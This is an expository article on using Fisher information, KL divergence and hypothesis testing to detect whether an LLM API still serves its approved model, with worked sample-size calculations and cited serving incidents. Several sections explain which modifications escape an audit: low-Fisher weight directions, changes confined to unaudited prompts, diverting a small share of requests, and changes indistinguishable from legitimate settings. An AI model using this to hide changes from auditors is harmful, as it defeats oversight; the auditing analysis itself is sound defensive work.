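# Fisher information and the limits of detecting changes to an AI model

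## Model changes as changes in a probability distribution

Fisher information measures how much information a sample of data carries about an unknown parameter of the distribution it came from. Information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space, uses Fisher information to measure the distance between nearby distributions. Both apply to a problem in AI oversight. A company or a regulator tests and approves a language model, which people then use through a remote service. An auditor later wants to know whether the service still runs the approved model. The auditor has a limited number of samples, and a small enough change to the model will not show up in them.

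Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same model. Providers do not always do so. In 2025 the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran three times under an altered system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text. Grok's provider blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined 31 commercial endpoints (each being one provider's service for one model) for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 produced a different distribution of text from the weights Meta had released. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints about the company's coding tool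 to a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and a new instruction in the system prompt.

A modification is a difference between the model under test and the reference model, the model the auditor expects to find. It can be in the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the numerical precision at which the provider stores them, the system prompt or the serving software. The auditor has either the reference model's weights or samples taken from it at an earlier date.

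### An audit as a hypothesis test

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Mathematically, the model is a map from prompts to probability distributions. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to output y after prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability under the served model. The output y can be a single token or a whole response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

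This description covers every kind of modification. Rounding the weights, fine-tuning them (training them further on new data) and rewriting the system prompt all replace P with some Q. An auditor who sees only outputs can detect the change only through the difference between P and Q.

The auditor draws prompts from an audit distribution π and compares the served model's answers with what the reference model would produce. Gao and colleagues frame this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and output y, and the alternative is that the two sides differ for at least one pair. Because π multiplies both sides, the null hypothesis still holds if the served model differs from the reference only on prompts that π gives zero probability.

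An auditor can raise a false alarm, which means reporting a change where there is none, or miss a change that is there. Power is one minus the miss rate. An audit that always returns the same verdict, whatever the samples, has a rate of zero for one of these errors, so either rate means little without the other. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents an audit method that works from returned text, reports both. It allows a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at any honest endpoint, and the highest rate measured across 26 such endpoints was 6.9%. It also simulates a provider that diverts about a tenth of 200 requests to an older release of the same model. With responses of at most 30 tokens, the power against one such substitute was 0.33, so the audit missed the substitution about two times in three.

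The choice of null hypothesis also determines which changes count as modifications. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the null is that the deployed model is behaviourally identical to the declared one. *API-TAIL* widens the null to a set of legitimate configurations, because honest providers choose different sampling settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and each choice shifts the distribution of text. Under strict equality, all of these choices count as modifications, even if the auditor has no reason to object to them.

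### Likelihood ratio, total variation and KL divergence

Suppose only two tokens can follow a prompt, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.50. After a modification, the served model gives 0.60 to "yes" and 0.40 to "no".

The likelihood ratio of an output is its probability under the modified model divided by its probability under the original, Q(y)/P(y). It is 1.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", so a "yes" is mild evidence of the modification and a "no" is mild evidence against it. For independent samples, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when both distributions are fully known, comparing this product with a threshold has at least as much power as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

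Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is "yes" and the distance is 0.10. An auditor with a single sample does best by reporting a change on seeing "yes", which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.50 and a miss rate of 0.40. These add up to 0.90, which is one minus the total variation distance, and no other rule gives a lower sum. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use this sum as the quantity that a change detector should minimise in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

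KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average log-likelihood ratio:

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y)/P(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, D(Q ‖ P) = 0.60 × 0.1823 − 0.40 × 0.2231, or about 0.0201 nats. On average, one sample from the modified model gives this much evidence for the modification. KL divergence is not symmetric, and exchanging P and Q gives 0.0204 nats. The two values converge as the change gets smaller.

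KL divergence is convenient for an auditor because, unlike total variation distance, it adds across independent samples. A hundred samples have exactly a hundred times the divergence of one, so the auditor can use the divergence per sample to calculate how many are needed to detect a change.

KL divergence and total variation distance measure how easily a statistician can tell two distributions apart, not how much the difference matters. *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (Mishra, Kumar and Wong, 2023) gives the example of two bell curves that become narrower while their centres draw together. For practical purposes both end up as a spike at zero, yet the KL divergence between them grows without limit, because the curves narrow faster than they approach each other and hardly overlap. Similarly, the total variation distance between a language model that always writes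 "colour" and one that always writes "color" is the maximum possible.

### The score and the Fisher information matrix

The distribution P_θ depends on a list of parameters θ, which for a language model can be all of its weights. The score is the gradient of the log-probability of an output with respect to those parameters, s(y) = ∇ log P_θ(y). Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as one parameter increases. The average score over outputs sampled from the model is zero, because P_θ(y) ∇ log P_θ(y) equals ∇P_θ(y), and these gradients sum to zero over all outputs since the probabilities always sum to one.

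The Fisher information matrix is the average of the score times its own transpose:

F = E[s(y) s(y)ᵀ]

With a single parameter, F is the variance of the score. If changing a parameter leaves the log-probability of every likely output almost unchanged, its score and Fisher information are both near zero.

The link to KL divergence takes a few lines of calculus. Let Δ be a small change in the parameters. Then

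D(P_θ ‖ P_θ+Δ) = −E[log P_θ+Δ(y) − log P_θ(y)],

where E averages over outputs of the unmodified model. Expanding the difference to second order gives

log P_θ+Δ(y) − log P_θ(y) ≈ Δᵀs(y) + ½ΔᵀH(y)Δ,

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. The term Δᵀs(y) averages to zero because the score does. For the other term, differentiating the logarithm twice gives

H(y) = ∇²P_θ(y)/P_θ(y) − s(y)s(y)ᵀ.

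The average of ∇²P_θ(y)/P_θ(y) is the sum of ∇²P_θ(y) over all outputs, which is zero, again because the probabilities sum to one. That leaves −F as the average of H(y). The two minus signs cancel, and

D(P_θ ‖ P_θ+Δ) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

The error is of third order in Δ, and swapping the two distributions makes no difference at this precision. The formula is quadratic, so halving a change cuts the evidence per sample to a quarter.

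The formula can be checked on the two-token model, with the probability p of "yes" as the only parameter. The score is 1/p when "yes" appears and −1/(1 − p) when "no" does, so at p = 0.50 it is either 2 or −2. Its square is 4 in both cases, so the Fisher information is 4. If p moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 4 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats, and the exact value is 0.00020004 nats.

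When a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the total variation distance is again 0.01, but the exact calculation gives 0.0031 nats of evidence, roughly sixteen times as much as in the first case. So a shift of one percentage point is much easier to detect in a rare token than in a common one. The Fisher information at p = 0.01 is about 101, so the quadratic formula gives 0.0051 nats. This is much too high because the formula assumes a small change, and here the probability doubles.

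In a real language model, the weights affect the probabilities through many layers of computation. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) split the effect of a small weight change on the first output token into two factors. These are the Jacobian J, which gives the rate at which each token's probability changes with each weight, and the Fisher information matrix of the token distribution, I(p). Together they give F = Jᵀ I(p) J. A weight change is easy to detect if it moves the probabilities a long way, or if sampling noise does little to hide the movement.

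The same construction works for changes to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, applies it to activations and finds that the quadratic formula is accurate for small disturbances in real models.

The formula requires Δ, the change in the weights, to be small. Rewriting the system prompt does not change the weights, and replacing the model with one of a different architecture leaves no common set of weights to compare. KL divergence and total variation distance still apply in those cases because they compare the output distributions directly.

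### Why the size of a weight change misleads

The Euclidean distance between a model's original and modified weights is a poor guide to what an auditor can detect. This distance measures how far the weights have moved, and is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them.

For example, a tiny network might use the product of its two weights, a and b, as the score for "yes". When a = b = 1, the logistic function converts this score to a probability of 0.73. Doubling a and halving b moves the weights a Euclidean distance of 1.12 but leaves the product at 1, so the outputs don't change. Increasing a alone by 1.12 moves the weights the same distance but raises the probability of "yes" to 0.89, a divergence of about 0.10 nats. At the starting point, the Fisher information is zero along the direction in which a rises and b falls at the same rate. This is called a null direction,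 and a small enough step along it has almost no effect on the outputs.

Large networks show a similar unevenness. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold, which is a loss of about 8.2 nats of log-probability on the average token. They then zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. The two results come from different models, so they are not a matched comparison like the one in the two-weight network, but they do show that neither the number of weights changed nor their magnitude predicts the damage.

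A deeper objection to Euclidean distance is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The shift from 0.50 to 0.51 can also be written in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The displacement is then 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the Fisher information is 0.25 instead of 4, but the product ½ΔᵀFΔ is 0.0002 nats either way. Picozzi makes the same point about activations. An engineer can re-express them in other coordinates and compensate in the next layer, changing the Euclidean distances between them without changing any output. In 1945 the statistician C. R. Rao observed that the Fisher matrix transforms so that the result is the same in all coordinates, and therefore defines a geometry on a family of distributions, now called the Fisher–Rao metric. Shun-ichi Amari later built much of modern information geometry on it.

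### Chentsov's theorem and the loss of information

Other measures of distance also stay the same under a change of coordinates. The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chentsov used sufficient statistics to show what is special about this one. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the parameters. If an auditor sends the same prompt a thousand times and gets "yes" or "no" each time, the number of "yes" answers is sufficient, because the order of the answers adds no information about p.

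By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is the only metric, or local measure of distance, that stays the same when sufficient statistics replace the full data, up to an overall scale. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, notes that the original proof covered only data with finitely many possible values. Others later extended it to continuous data under various assumptions, and *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates the original in Amari's language. The finite version covers many cases for language models, because a vocabulary is finite and so is the set of responses up to a given length.

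A summary that is not sufficient loses information, and no summary can add any. Mishra and colleagues derive this from the data-processing inequality, under which passing two distributions through the same processing step, even a random one, never increases the KL divergence between them. For distributions that differ by a small Δ, this means that discarding or coarsening data never increases ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix, whatever the direction of Δ.

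Suppose a modification changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. An auditor who records every token gains about 0.010 nats of evidence of the change per sample. An auditor who records only whether the first token appeared gains none from any number of samples, because that token's probability is still 0.50.

Benchmarks coarsen data in much this way. Gao and colleagues warn that a test that records only whether an answer passes an automatic check can miss differences between distributions. In the experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, zeroing the critical weights of the larger OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of four-way multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The two measurements use different texts, but the researchers attribute the contrast to the scoring, because a model can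 still choose the likeliest of four fixed answers after its ability to write has collapsed.

The same inequality ranks the kinds of access an auditor may have. Black-box access shows only output text, grey-box access adds token log-probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights. The weights and the serving software together determine the log-probabilities, and the text is sampled from the distribution that the log-probabilities describe. Text can therefore never carry more information about a weight change than the log-probabilities do, and the log-probabilities can never carry more than the weights do.

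Log-probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next, because each request shares a batch of computation with other users' requests and because requests run on different chips. If they were exact and repeatable, a single query would reveal any change that affected them. Even with this noise, they provide much more information than text. Chauvin and colleagues compared detectors on 290 altered versions of five small models, scoring each detector by the probability that it ranks a modified model above an unmodified one (0.5 is guessing). A detector that used the log-probabilities of one output token scored 0.915 with about 50 tokens per test. A text-based detector scored 0.670 with about 49,000 tokens, and another, which used multiple-choice algebra questions, scored 0.878 with about 220,000.

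The ranking compares the best possible tests on the same prompts, so a black-box auditor with well-chosen prompts can do better than a grey-box auditor with poor ones. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues reports black-box detection on a par with the best grey-box methods, using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more next tokens tie for the highest score. White-box access ranks highest against every modification only if the auditor can see the whole serving configuration as well as the weights. The weights hold no information about a changed system prompt or a bug in the serving software, while the text of the responses may hold some. An auditor who had inspected only the weights behind Anthropic's coding tool in April 2026 would have learned nothing about its three faults.

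### The Fisher matrix of an audit

Everything so far concerns a single prompt, and an audit uses many. Since the auditor draws prompts from the same distribution π whichever model is being served, the prompts themselves are no evidence either way. The KL divergence per sample is the average of the divergences at each prompt, and the Fisher matrix averages in the same way:

F_π = Σ π(x) F(x)

Here F(x) is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution after prompt x. For responses longer than one token, F(x) is the sum of the expected contributions from each position in the response.

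The averaged Fisher matrix depends on both the model and the prompts. Suppose a modification affects only one prompt, where it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60, a divergence of about 0.02 nats. If that prompt makes up half of the audit, the average divergence per sample is 0.01 nats. If it makes up one in a thousand prompts, the average is 0.00002. If the auditor never sends it, the average is zero and no number of samples will reveal the change. A weight change is therefore detectable or undetectable only relative to a particular audit distribution. A change along a low-Fisher direction barely alters the outputs on one set of prompts, but the same change may be easy to detect on another.

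Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a model's outputs on more than one kind of prompt. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and then tested it on unrelated passages from Wikipedia. Their test detected the change with more than 50% power after 42 training steps.

Faults in the serving software can be far more selective. The caching bug that Anthropic describes discarded the model's earlier reasoning only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On an audit of fresh, single prompts, the average KL divergence it caused would have been exactly zero. The new system-prompt instruction, which limited the length of responses, showed no problems in several weeks of internal testing. When the engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

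## Working out how many samples a given change requires

The number of samples needed to detect a change is easiest to calculate when the change is fully specified. The auditor then knows P, the output distribution of the reference model, and Q, the distribution that the modification would produce, and must decide which of them generated n independent samples. Real auditors seldom know Q, but an auditor who knows less about the change can't do better on the same prompts. The number of samples for a fully specified change is therefore a lower bound for every audit that uses those prompts.

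The main example is again the prompt with two possible answers. The reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.50, and the modified model with probability 0.51.

### The most powerful test

The Neyman–Pearson test reports a change if the product of the likelihood ratios exceeds a threshold c. Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026), in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, give the general form, in which the test also reports a change with some fixed probability when the product equals c. This lets the auditor set the false-alarm rate to any chosen value α.

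The proof of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that no other test with a false-alarm rate of α or less has more power, is short. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities of a whole set of samples y. Let φ(y) be the probability that the Neyman–Pearson test reports a change on seeing y, and φ′(y) the same probability for a rival test. Where Q(y) is greater than cP(y), φ is 1, so φ − φ′ cannot be negative. Where Q(y) is less than cP(y), φ is 0, so φ − φ′ cannot be positive. Either way, the product (φ − φ′)(Q − cP) is at least zero, and adding it up over all possible y gives

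power(φ) − power(φ′) ≥ c × [false-alarm rate(φ) − false-alarm rate(φ′)].

If the rival's false-alarm rate is no higher than α, the right-hand side is at least zero, and the rival has no more power.

In the example, each "yes" multiplies the ratio by 1.02 and each "no" multiplies it by 0.98. The product depends only on how many times "yes" appears, so the best test counts the "yes" answers. With 100 samples and a false-alarm rate of 5%, its power is about 7%, compared with 5% for an auditor who ignores the samples and reports a change at random one time in twenty.

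### Limits that apply to every test

For n samples, as for one, the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is one minus the total variation distance (TV), here between the two distributions of the whole set of samples. Bruno and colleagues note that this distance can be hard to compute when n is large. Statisticians therefore bound it using the KL divergence, which for n independent samples is n times the divergence for one.

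The best known is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). With a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, it implies that

α + β ≥ 1 − √(n·KL/2).

Here KL is the divergence per sample, in either direction. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) points out that this limit excludes nothing once the total divergence n·KL passes 2 nats, because the right-hand side is then negative. In the example that happens at 10,000 samples, so Pinsker's inequality cannot show that an auditor needs more than that, even for error rates of one in a billion.

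The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does not have this problem. In its most common form it is

α + β ≥ ½ exp(−n·KL).

Canonne gives a proof that 1 − TV ≥ ½ exp(−KL). For any two distributions P and Q, the sum over all y of the smaller of P(y) and Q(y) is 1 − TV, and the sum of the larger is 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least the square of Σ√(P(y)Q(y)). By Jensen's inequality, that square is at least exp(−KL). So (1 + TV)(1 − TV) ≥ exp(−KL), and the bound follows because 1 + TV is at most 2. For n independent samples, the exponent becomes −n·KL.

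An auditor who wants the two error rates to sum to 0.1 therefore needs n·KL of at least ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Each sample in the example contributes 0.0002 nats, so the minimum is about 8,000 samples. Pinsker's inequality gives nearly the same figure at this error level. For a summed error of 0.001, the Bretagnolle–Huber minimum is about 31,000 samples, while Pinsker's is just under 10,000.

The samples can come from different prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on comparing AI models by human preference, applies the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to judgments that differ in how strongly they favour one model. The total divergence is the sum of the individual judgments' divergences, and an auditor can add up the divergences from different prompts in the same way.

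### The rate at which misses fall

The Chernoff–Stein lemma covers an auditor who fixes the false-alarm rate and keeps collecting samples. The miss rate of the best test then falls roughly as

β ≈ exp(−n·D(P ‖ Q)),

in the sense that −(1/n) ln β approaches D(P ‖ Q) as n grows. The reference distribution comes first because a miss occurs when samples from the modified model happen to resemble samples from the reference. The probability of that coincidence shrinks at the rate D(P ‖ Q). In the example, about 11,500 further samples eventually cut the miss rate by a factor of ten.

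The lemma describes the slope of the curve for very large n, so it is a bad way to choose a sample size. Setting exp(−n·D) equal to 0.05 gives about 15,000 samples, but with a 5% false-alarm rate the best test on 15,000 samples still misses the change 21% of the time. Volker Strassen's refinement of the lemma, which *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (2024) revisits, accounts for most of this discrepancy. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) obtains the Chernoff–Stein lemma as a corollary of an expansion of this kind. The expansion's leading term, n·D, is followed by a correction that grows as √n and depends on how much the log-likelihood ratio varies from sample to sample. For small changes, the correction is large relative to the leading term. In the example, it exceeds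 the leading term until the auditor has collected about 27,000 samples.

The other direction of the divergence, D(Q ‖ P), matters to an auditor who needs extremely few false alarms, perhaps because they test thousands of endpoints every day. Bruno and colleagues consider a false-alarm rate that falls as exp(−nr). The miss rate still goes to zero if r is below D(Q ‖ P), but it goes to one if r is above D(Q ‖ P).

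### Changes of order 1/√n

A more accurate sample size comes from the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio itself. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the expansion that produced the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ also gives, for n samples,

ln [Q(y)/P(y)] ≈ Δᵀ[s(y₁) + … + s(yₙ)] − ½ nΔᵀFΔ,

where s is the score. Under the reference model, the scores average zero and their covariance matrix is F. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to a normal distribution when n is large. Write d² for nΔᵀFΔ. The log-likelihood ratio then has a mean of −½d² under the reference model and +½d² under the modified one, with a variance of d² in both cases. So the auditor's problem is to tell apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart.

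Lucien Le Cam introduced this approximation in 1960 under the name local asymptotic normality. The Stanford lecture slides *Local Asymptotics and Optimality* give it for any family of distributions that varies smoothly enough with its parameters.

The separation d is √n times the size of the change as measured by F. If the change shrinks faster than 1/√n as the auditor collects more samples, the two curves merge and the best test becomes no better than guessing. If it shrinks more slowly, the curves move apart and detection becomes certain. Only when the change is of order 1/√n does the best test remain better than guessing without becoming certain. Chauvin and colleagues call this the regime in which testing is "neither trivial nor impossible", and use it to analyse the first token of a language model's output.

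The required sample size follows directly. Let z_α be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, so that z₀.₀₅ = 1.645. To keep the false-alarm rate at α, the auditor places the threshold z_α standard deviations above the reference mean. The modified mean is d standard deviations above the reference mean, which gives

power ≈ Φ(√(nΔᵀFΔ) − z_α),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A miss rate of β requires d = z_α + z_β, and therefore

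n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / (ΔᵀFΔ).

In the example, F is 4 and Δ is 0.01, so ΔᵀFΔ is 0.0004. For error rates of 5% each, (1.645 + 1.645)² is 10.82, so n is about 27,000. The table shows how the power rises as n increases to that number, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Samples | Separation d | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 27,000 | 3.3 | 95% |
| 40,000 | 4.0 | 99% |

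Stricter error rates increase n fairly slowly. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to one in a million, with misses still at 5%, raises n to about 102,000, less than four times as many. Smaller changes require many more samples, because n grows with the inverse square of Δ. Detecting a shift from 0.50 to 0.501 takes 2.7 million samples with both error rates at 5%. With a language model, the auditor can reduce n by choosing prompts and sampling settings that make ΔᵀFΔ larger.

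### Why the Bretagnolle–Huber minimum is so much lower

The error rates of 5% and 5% add up to 0.1, and for two bell curves of equal width, the sum is lowest when the two rates are equal. The 27,000 samples and the Bretagnolle–Huber minimum of 8,000 therefore apply to the same problem, reaching a summed error of 0.1. With only 8,000 samples, the best test has a summed error of about 0.37.

Some of the gap arises because the inequality is loose. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor of ½ to exp(−1/e), or about 0.69, which raises the minimum to 9,700 samples. The best possible limit based on KL divergence alone, known as Vajda's tight lower bound, is the smallest divergence that two distributions can have at a given total variation distance. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) expresses this bound in terms of the summed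 error. A sum of 0.1 requires at least 2.30 nats, or about 11,500 samples.

The rest of the gap arises because KL divergence is an average. A limit based only on the divergence has to hold for every pair of distributions with that divergence, and some pairs are much easier to tell apart than others. For example, if an outcome has probability 0.1 under the reference and is certain after the modification, the divergence D(Q ‖ P) is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. An auditor who reports a change on seeing the outcome never misses a change and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1 when the model is unchanged, so 2.30 nats are enough for a summed error of 0.1.

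In the coin-like example, the evidence is spread over thousands of answers that each carry very little, and many of them favor the wrong hypothesis. When the average total is 2.30 nats, its standard deviation is about 2.15, and the two bell curves overlap so much that the lowest achievable summed error is 0.28. The auditor has to keep sampling until the average total reaches 5.4 nats. As the target error rate shrinks, the ratio of the actual requirement to the Bretagnolle–Huber minimum rises slowly from 3.4 towards 4, because the summed error of two bell curves falls roughly as exp(−n·KL/4).

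The sum Σ√(P(y)Q(y)) from the proof above is a better guide to sample size than KL divergence is. One minus this sum is the squared Hellinger distance, h². *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates the classical result that the number of samples needed to bring the summed error below 0.1 is of order 1/h². Here 1/h² is 20,000. Bruno and colleagues also give an upper limit that holds exactly at any sample size. For two error rates of δ each, the best test needs no more than

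ln(1/(2δ)) / (−ln Σ√(P(y)Q(y)))

samples, rounded up. That is about 46,000 in the example. The normal approximation gives a figure between the proven limits, and for a count of "yes" answers this large it is accurate to well under 1%.

### Estimating a change instead of detecting it

An auditor may also want to know how large a change is. The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precisely they can estimate this. For one unknown parameter, any unbiased estimator (one that is right on average, whatever the true value) has a variance of at least 1/(nF), where n is the number of samples and F is the Fisher information per sample. The estimator must be unbiased for this limit to hold, because one that always returned 0.50 would have zero variance.

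With 27,000 samples, the standard error of the estimated probability of "yes" is at least 0.003, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.006 on either side. The auditor can reliably distinguish 0.51 from 0.50, but an estimate of 0.51 is compatible with anything from 0.504 to 0.516. Measuring the 0.01 shift to within 10% at the same confidence takes about 960,000 samples, roughly 35 times as many as detecting it.

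With several parameters, it can be possible to detect a specified change even when the individual parameters can't be estimated. The outputs of the two-weight network in the previous section depend only on the product of a and b, so no number of samples is enough to estimate the two weights separately. But about 5,500 samples are enough to detect a specified rise in a from 1 to 1.1 with b unchanged at 1, for which ΔᵀFΔ is about 0.002.

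### Nuisance parameters

That last calculation is valid only if the auditor knows that b has not changed. If b may have changed by an unknown amount, the auditor cannot tell a rise in a from a rise in b. Statisticians call b a nuisance parameter because it affects the data but is not what the auditor wants to know about.

Let parameter 1 be the modification and parameter 2 the nuisance, with scores s₁ and s₂. If parameter 2 is known, the information about the modification is F₁₁, the variance of s₁. If it is unknown, the auditor must not count evidence that a change in the nuisance could also have produced. They can remove it by using the combination

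s₁ − (F₁₂/F₂₂) s₂,

which is uncorrelated with s₂. To first order, a small error in the nuisance parameter does not shift the average of this combination. Its variance is F₁₁ − F₁₂²/F₂₂, and this is the information that remains. Its reciprocal is the top-left entry of the inverse matrix, (F⁻¹)₁₁. The Cramér–Rao limit on the variance therefore rises from 1/(nF₁₁) to (F⁻¹)₁₁/n, and the sample size for detecting a modification of size δ becomes

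n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² (F⁻¹)₁₁ / δ².

*Classical asymptotics in statistics*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, derives the matrix form of the bound and shows that treating each parameter separately gives a weaker limit. The two limits are equal only if the scores are uncorrelated. In the two-weight network the scores are identical, so no information remains about either weight when the other is unknown.

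The most common nuisance parameter in an audit comes from the reference model. An auditor who has only earlier samples, and not the weights, must estimate the reference probability of "yes" instead of computing it. Suppose that half of all the samples come from the reference model, which answers "yes" with an unknown probability p near 0.50, and half from the served model, which answers "yes" with probability p + δ. With δ as the first parameter and p as the second, the Fisher matrix per sample has F₁₁ = 2, F₁₂ = 2 and F₂₂ = 4. The information about δ that remains after accounting for the unknown p is 2 − 4/4 = 1, so (F⁻¹)₁₁ is 1, whereas 1/F₁₁ is 0.5.

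To detect a shift of 0.01 at the same error rates, this auditor needs about 108,000 samples, 54,000 from each model, instead of 27,000 from the served model alone. The number doubles because the auditor doesn't know p, and doubles again because the auditor must also sample the reference model. If the auditor has stored reference samples from the time of approval, the number of new samples required falls towards 27,000 as that stock grows.

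Undocumented sampling settings and default system prompts are also nuisance parameters if the auditor regards them as legitimate. When a modification shifts the outputs exactly as a legitimate setting could, the remaining Fisher information is zero and the auditor cannot tell the two apart.

### A bound for changes that are not small

The Cramér–Rao bound comes from derivatives at a single point. The Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound instead compares two distributions that may be any distance apart, using the chi-squared divergence

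χ²(Q ‖ P) = Σ (Q(y) − P(y))² / P(y).

Let T be any number that the auditor calculates from the samples. The difference between its averages under Q and P is Σ(Q(y) − P(y))T(y). Subtracting the average of T under P from every T(y) leaves this sum unchanged, because Q − P adds up to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(average of T under Q − average of T under P)² ≤ χ²(Q ‖ P) × (variance of T under P).

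If T is an unbiased estimator of a parameter whose value is θ under P and θ′ under Q, its variance under P is at least (θ′ − θ)²/χ²(Q ‖ P). For n independent samples, (1 + χ²)ⁿ − 1 replaces χ². The Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound is the largest of these lower bounds over all θ′. As θ′ approaches θ, the lower bound approaches the Cramér–Rao bound, so the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound is always at least as strong.

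T can also be the audit's verdict, with 1 for "changed" and 0 for "unchanged". Its variance under the reference model is α(1 − α), and the inequality becomes a limit on power:

(power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)[(1 + χ²)ⁿ − 1].

For a shift in probability from 0.50 to 0.60, χ² is 0.04, and no test can achieve error rates of 5% each with fewer than 74 samples. By the normal approximation, the number actually needed is about 270. The 74-sample limit is loose because (1 + χ²)ⁿ grows exponentially, but this kind of limit holds for any size of change, even if the two models share no weights.

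Chi-squared divergence is also exactly the Fisher information in one important case. Suppose that a provider sends a random fraction ε of requests to a modified model and the rest to the approved one. The overall output distribution is P + ε(Q − P). At ε = 0, the score for ε is (Q − P)/P, whose variance is χ²(Q ‖ P). However drastic the modification, using it for a small enough share of requests makes a small change to the overall distribution, and the number of samples is

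n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / (ε²χ²).

If the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.50, the modified model does so with probability 0.60, and a tenth of requests go to the modified model, the overall probability is 0.51. Detecting the substitution then takes 27,000 samples, compared with about 270 when every request goes to the modified model.

### Where the calculation fails

The sample-size formula, like the quadratic formula it comes from, is inaccurate for large changes. When a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the sample-size formula gives 1,070 samples with the reference model's value of F and 2,120 with the modified model's. An exact calculation for 5% error rates gives between 1,500 and 1,600. An auditor who knows both distributions can avoid the problem by computing the error rates directly or simulating the test.

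The power formula can also fail when token probabilities are near zero. Chauvin and colleagues derive it for tokens whose probabilities stay away from zero, because a rare token can contribute so much to the log-likelihood ratio that the total is far from normally distributed. The Fisher information is infinite when a probability is exactly zero. Suppose the reference model never produces a certain token and the modified model produces it 1% of the time. A single appearance proves the change, so there are no false alarms, and the auditor misses the change only if the token never appears. About 300 samples reduce the miss rate to 5%. If the modified model produces the token with probability ε, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

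*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses this pair of distributions to show that the number of samples needed can depend on which one is the reference. When the reference never produces the token, 300 samples are enough to detect that it has appeared, even if the auditor allows only one false alarm in a million. If instead the reference produces the token 1% of the time and the modified model never does, the auditor needs about 1,400 samples before the token's absence would be a one-in-a-million coincidence. The Hellinger distance is the same in both directions, so a rule based on it alone can't capture this difference.

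The final assumption is that the samples are independent. If a service answers repeated prompts from a cache, a thousand identical responses may amount to one sample. Weaker dependence also increases the number of samples required. Suppose that requests arrive in groups of ten that share a batch of computation, and that the evidence from any two requests in a group has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the total is then 1.9 times what it would be if the requests were independent, and detecting the shift from 0.50 to 0.51 takes about 51,000 samples instead of 27,000. An auditor who doesn't know about the correlation and keeps the old threshold has a false-alarm rate of nearly 12% instead of 5%.

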